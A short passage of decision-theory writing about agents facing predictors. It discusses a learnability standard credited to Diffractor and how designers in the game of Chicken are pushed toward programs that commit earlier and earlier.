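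Diffractor recommends a learning-theory standard that requires a program to approach good behaviour in every environment of a given class. It doesn't need an exact prior over the class, but no program can meet it if the class is too varied. Somebody still has to pick a class narrow enough to learn and wide enough to include the predictors the agent will meet. Trials could help with that choice if the agent meets similar predictors often enough.

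The choice is harder still when other designers are also choosing programs. In the game of Chicken, a designer can gain by installing a program that commits earlier than its opponent, provided the opponent finds out in time to swerve. The opponent's designer has the same incentive, so each has a reason to keep reducing f until both programs commit based on beliefs that neither designer would trust.
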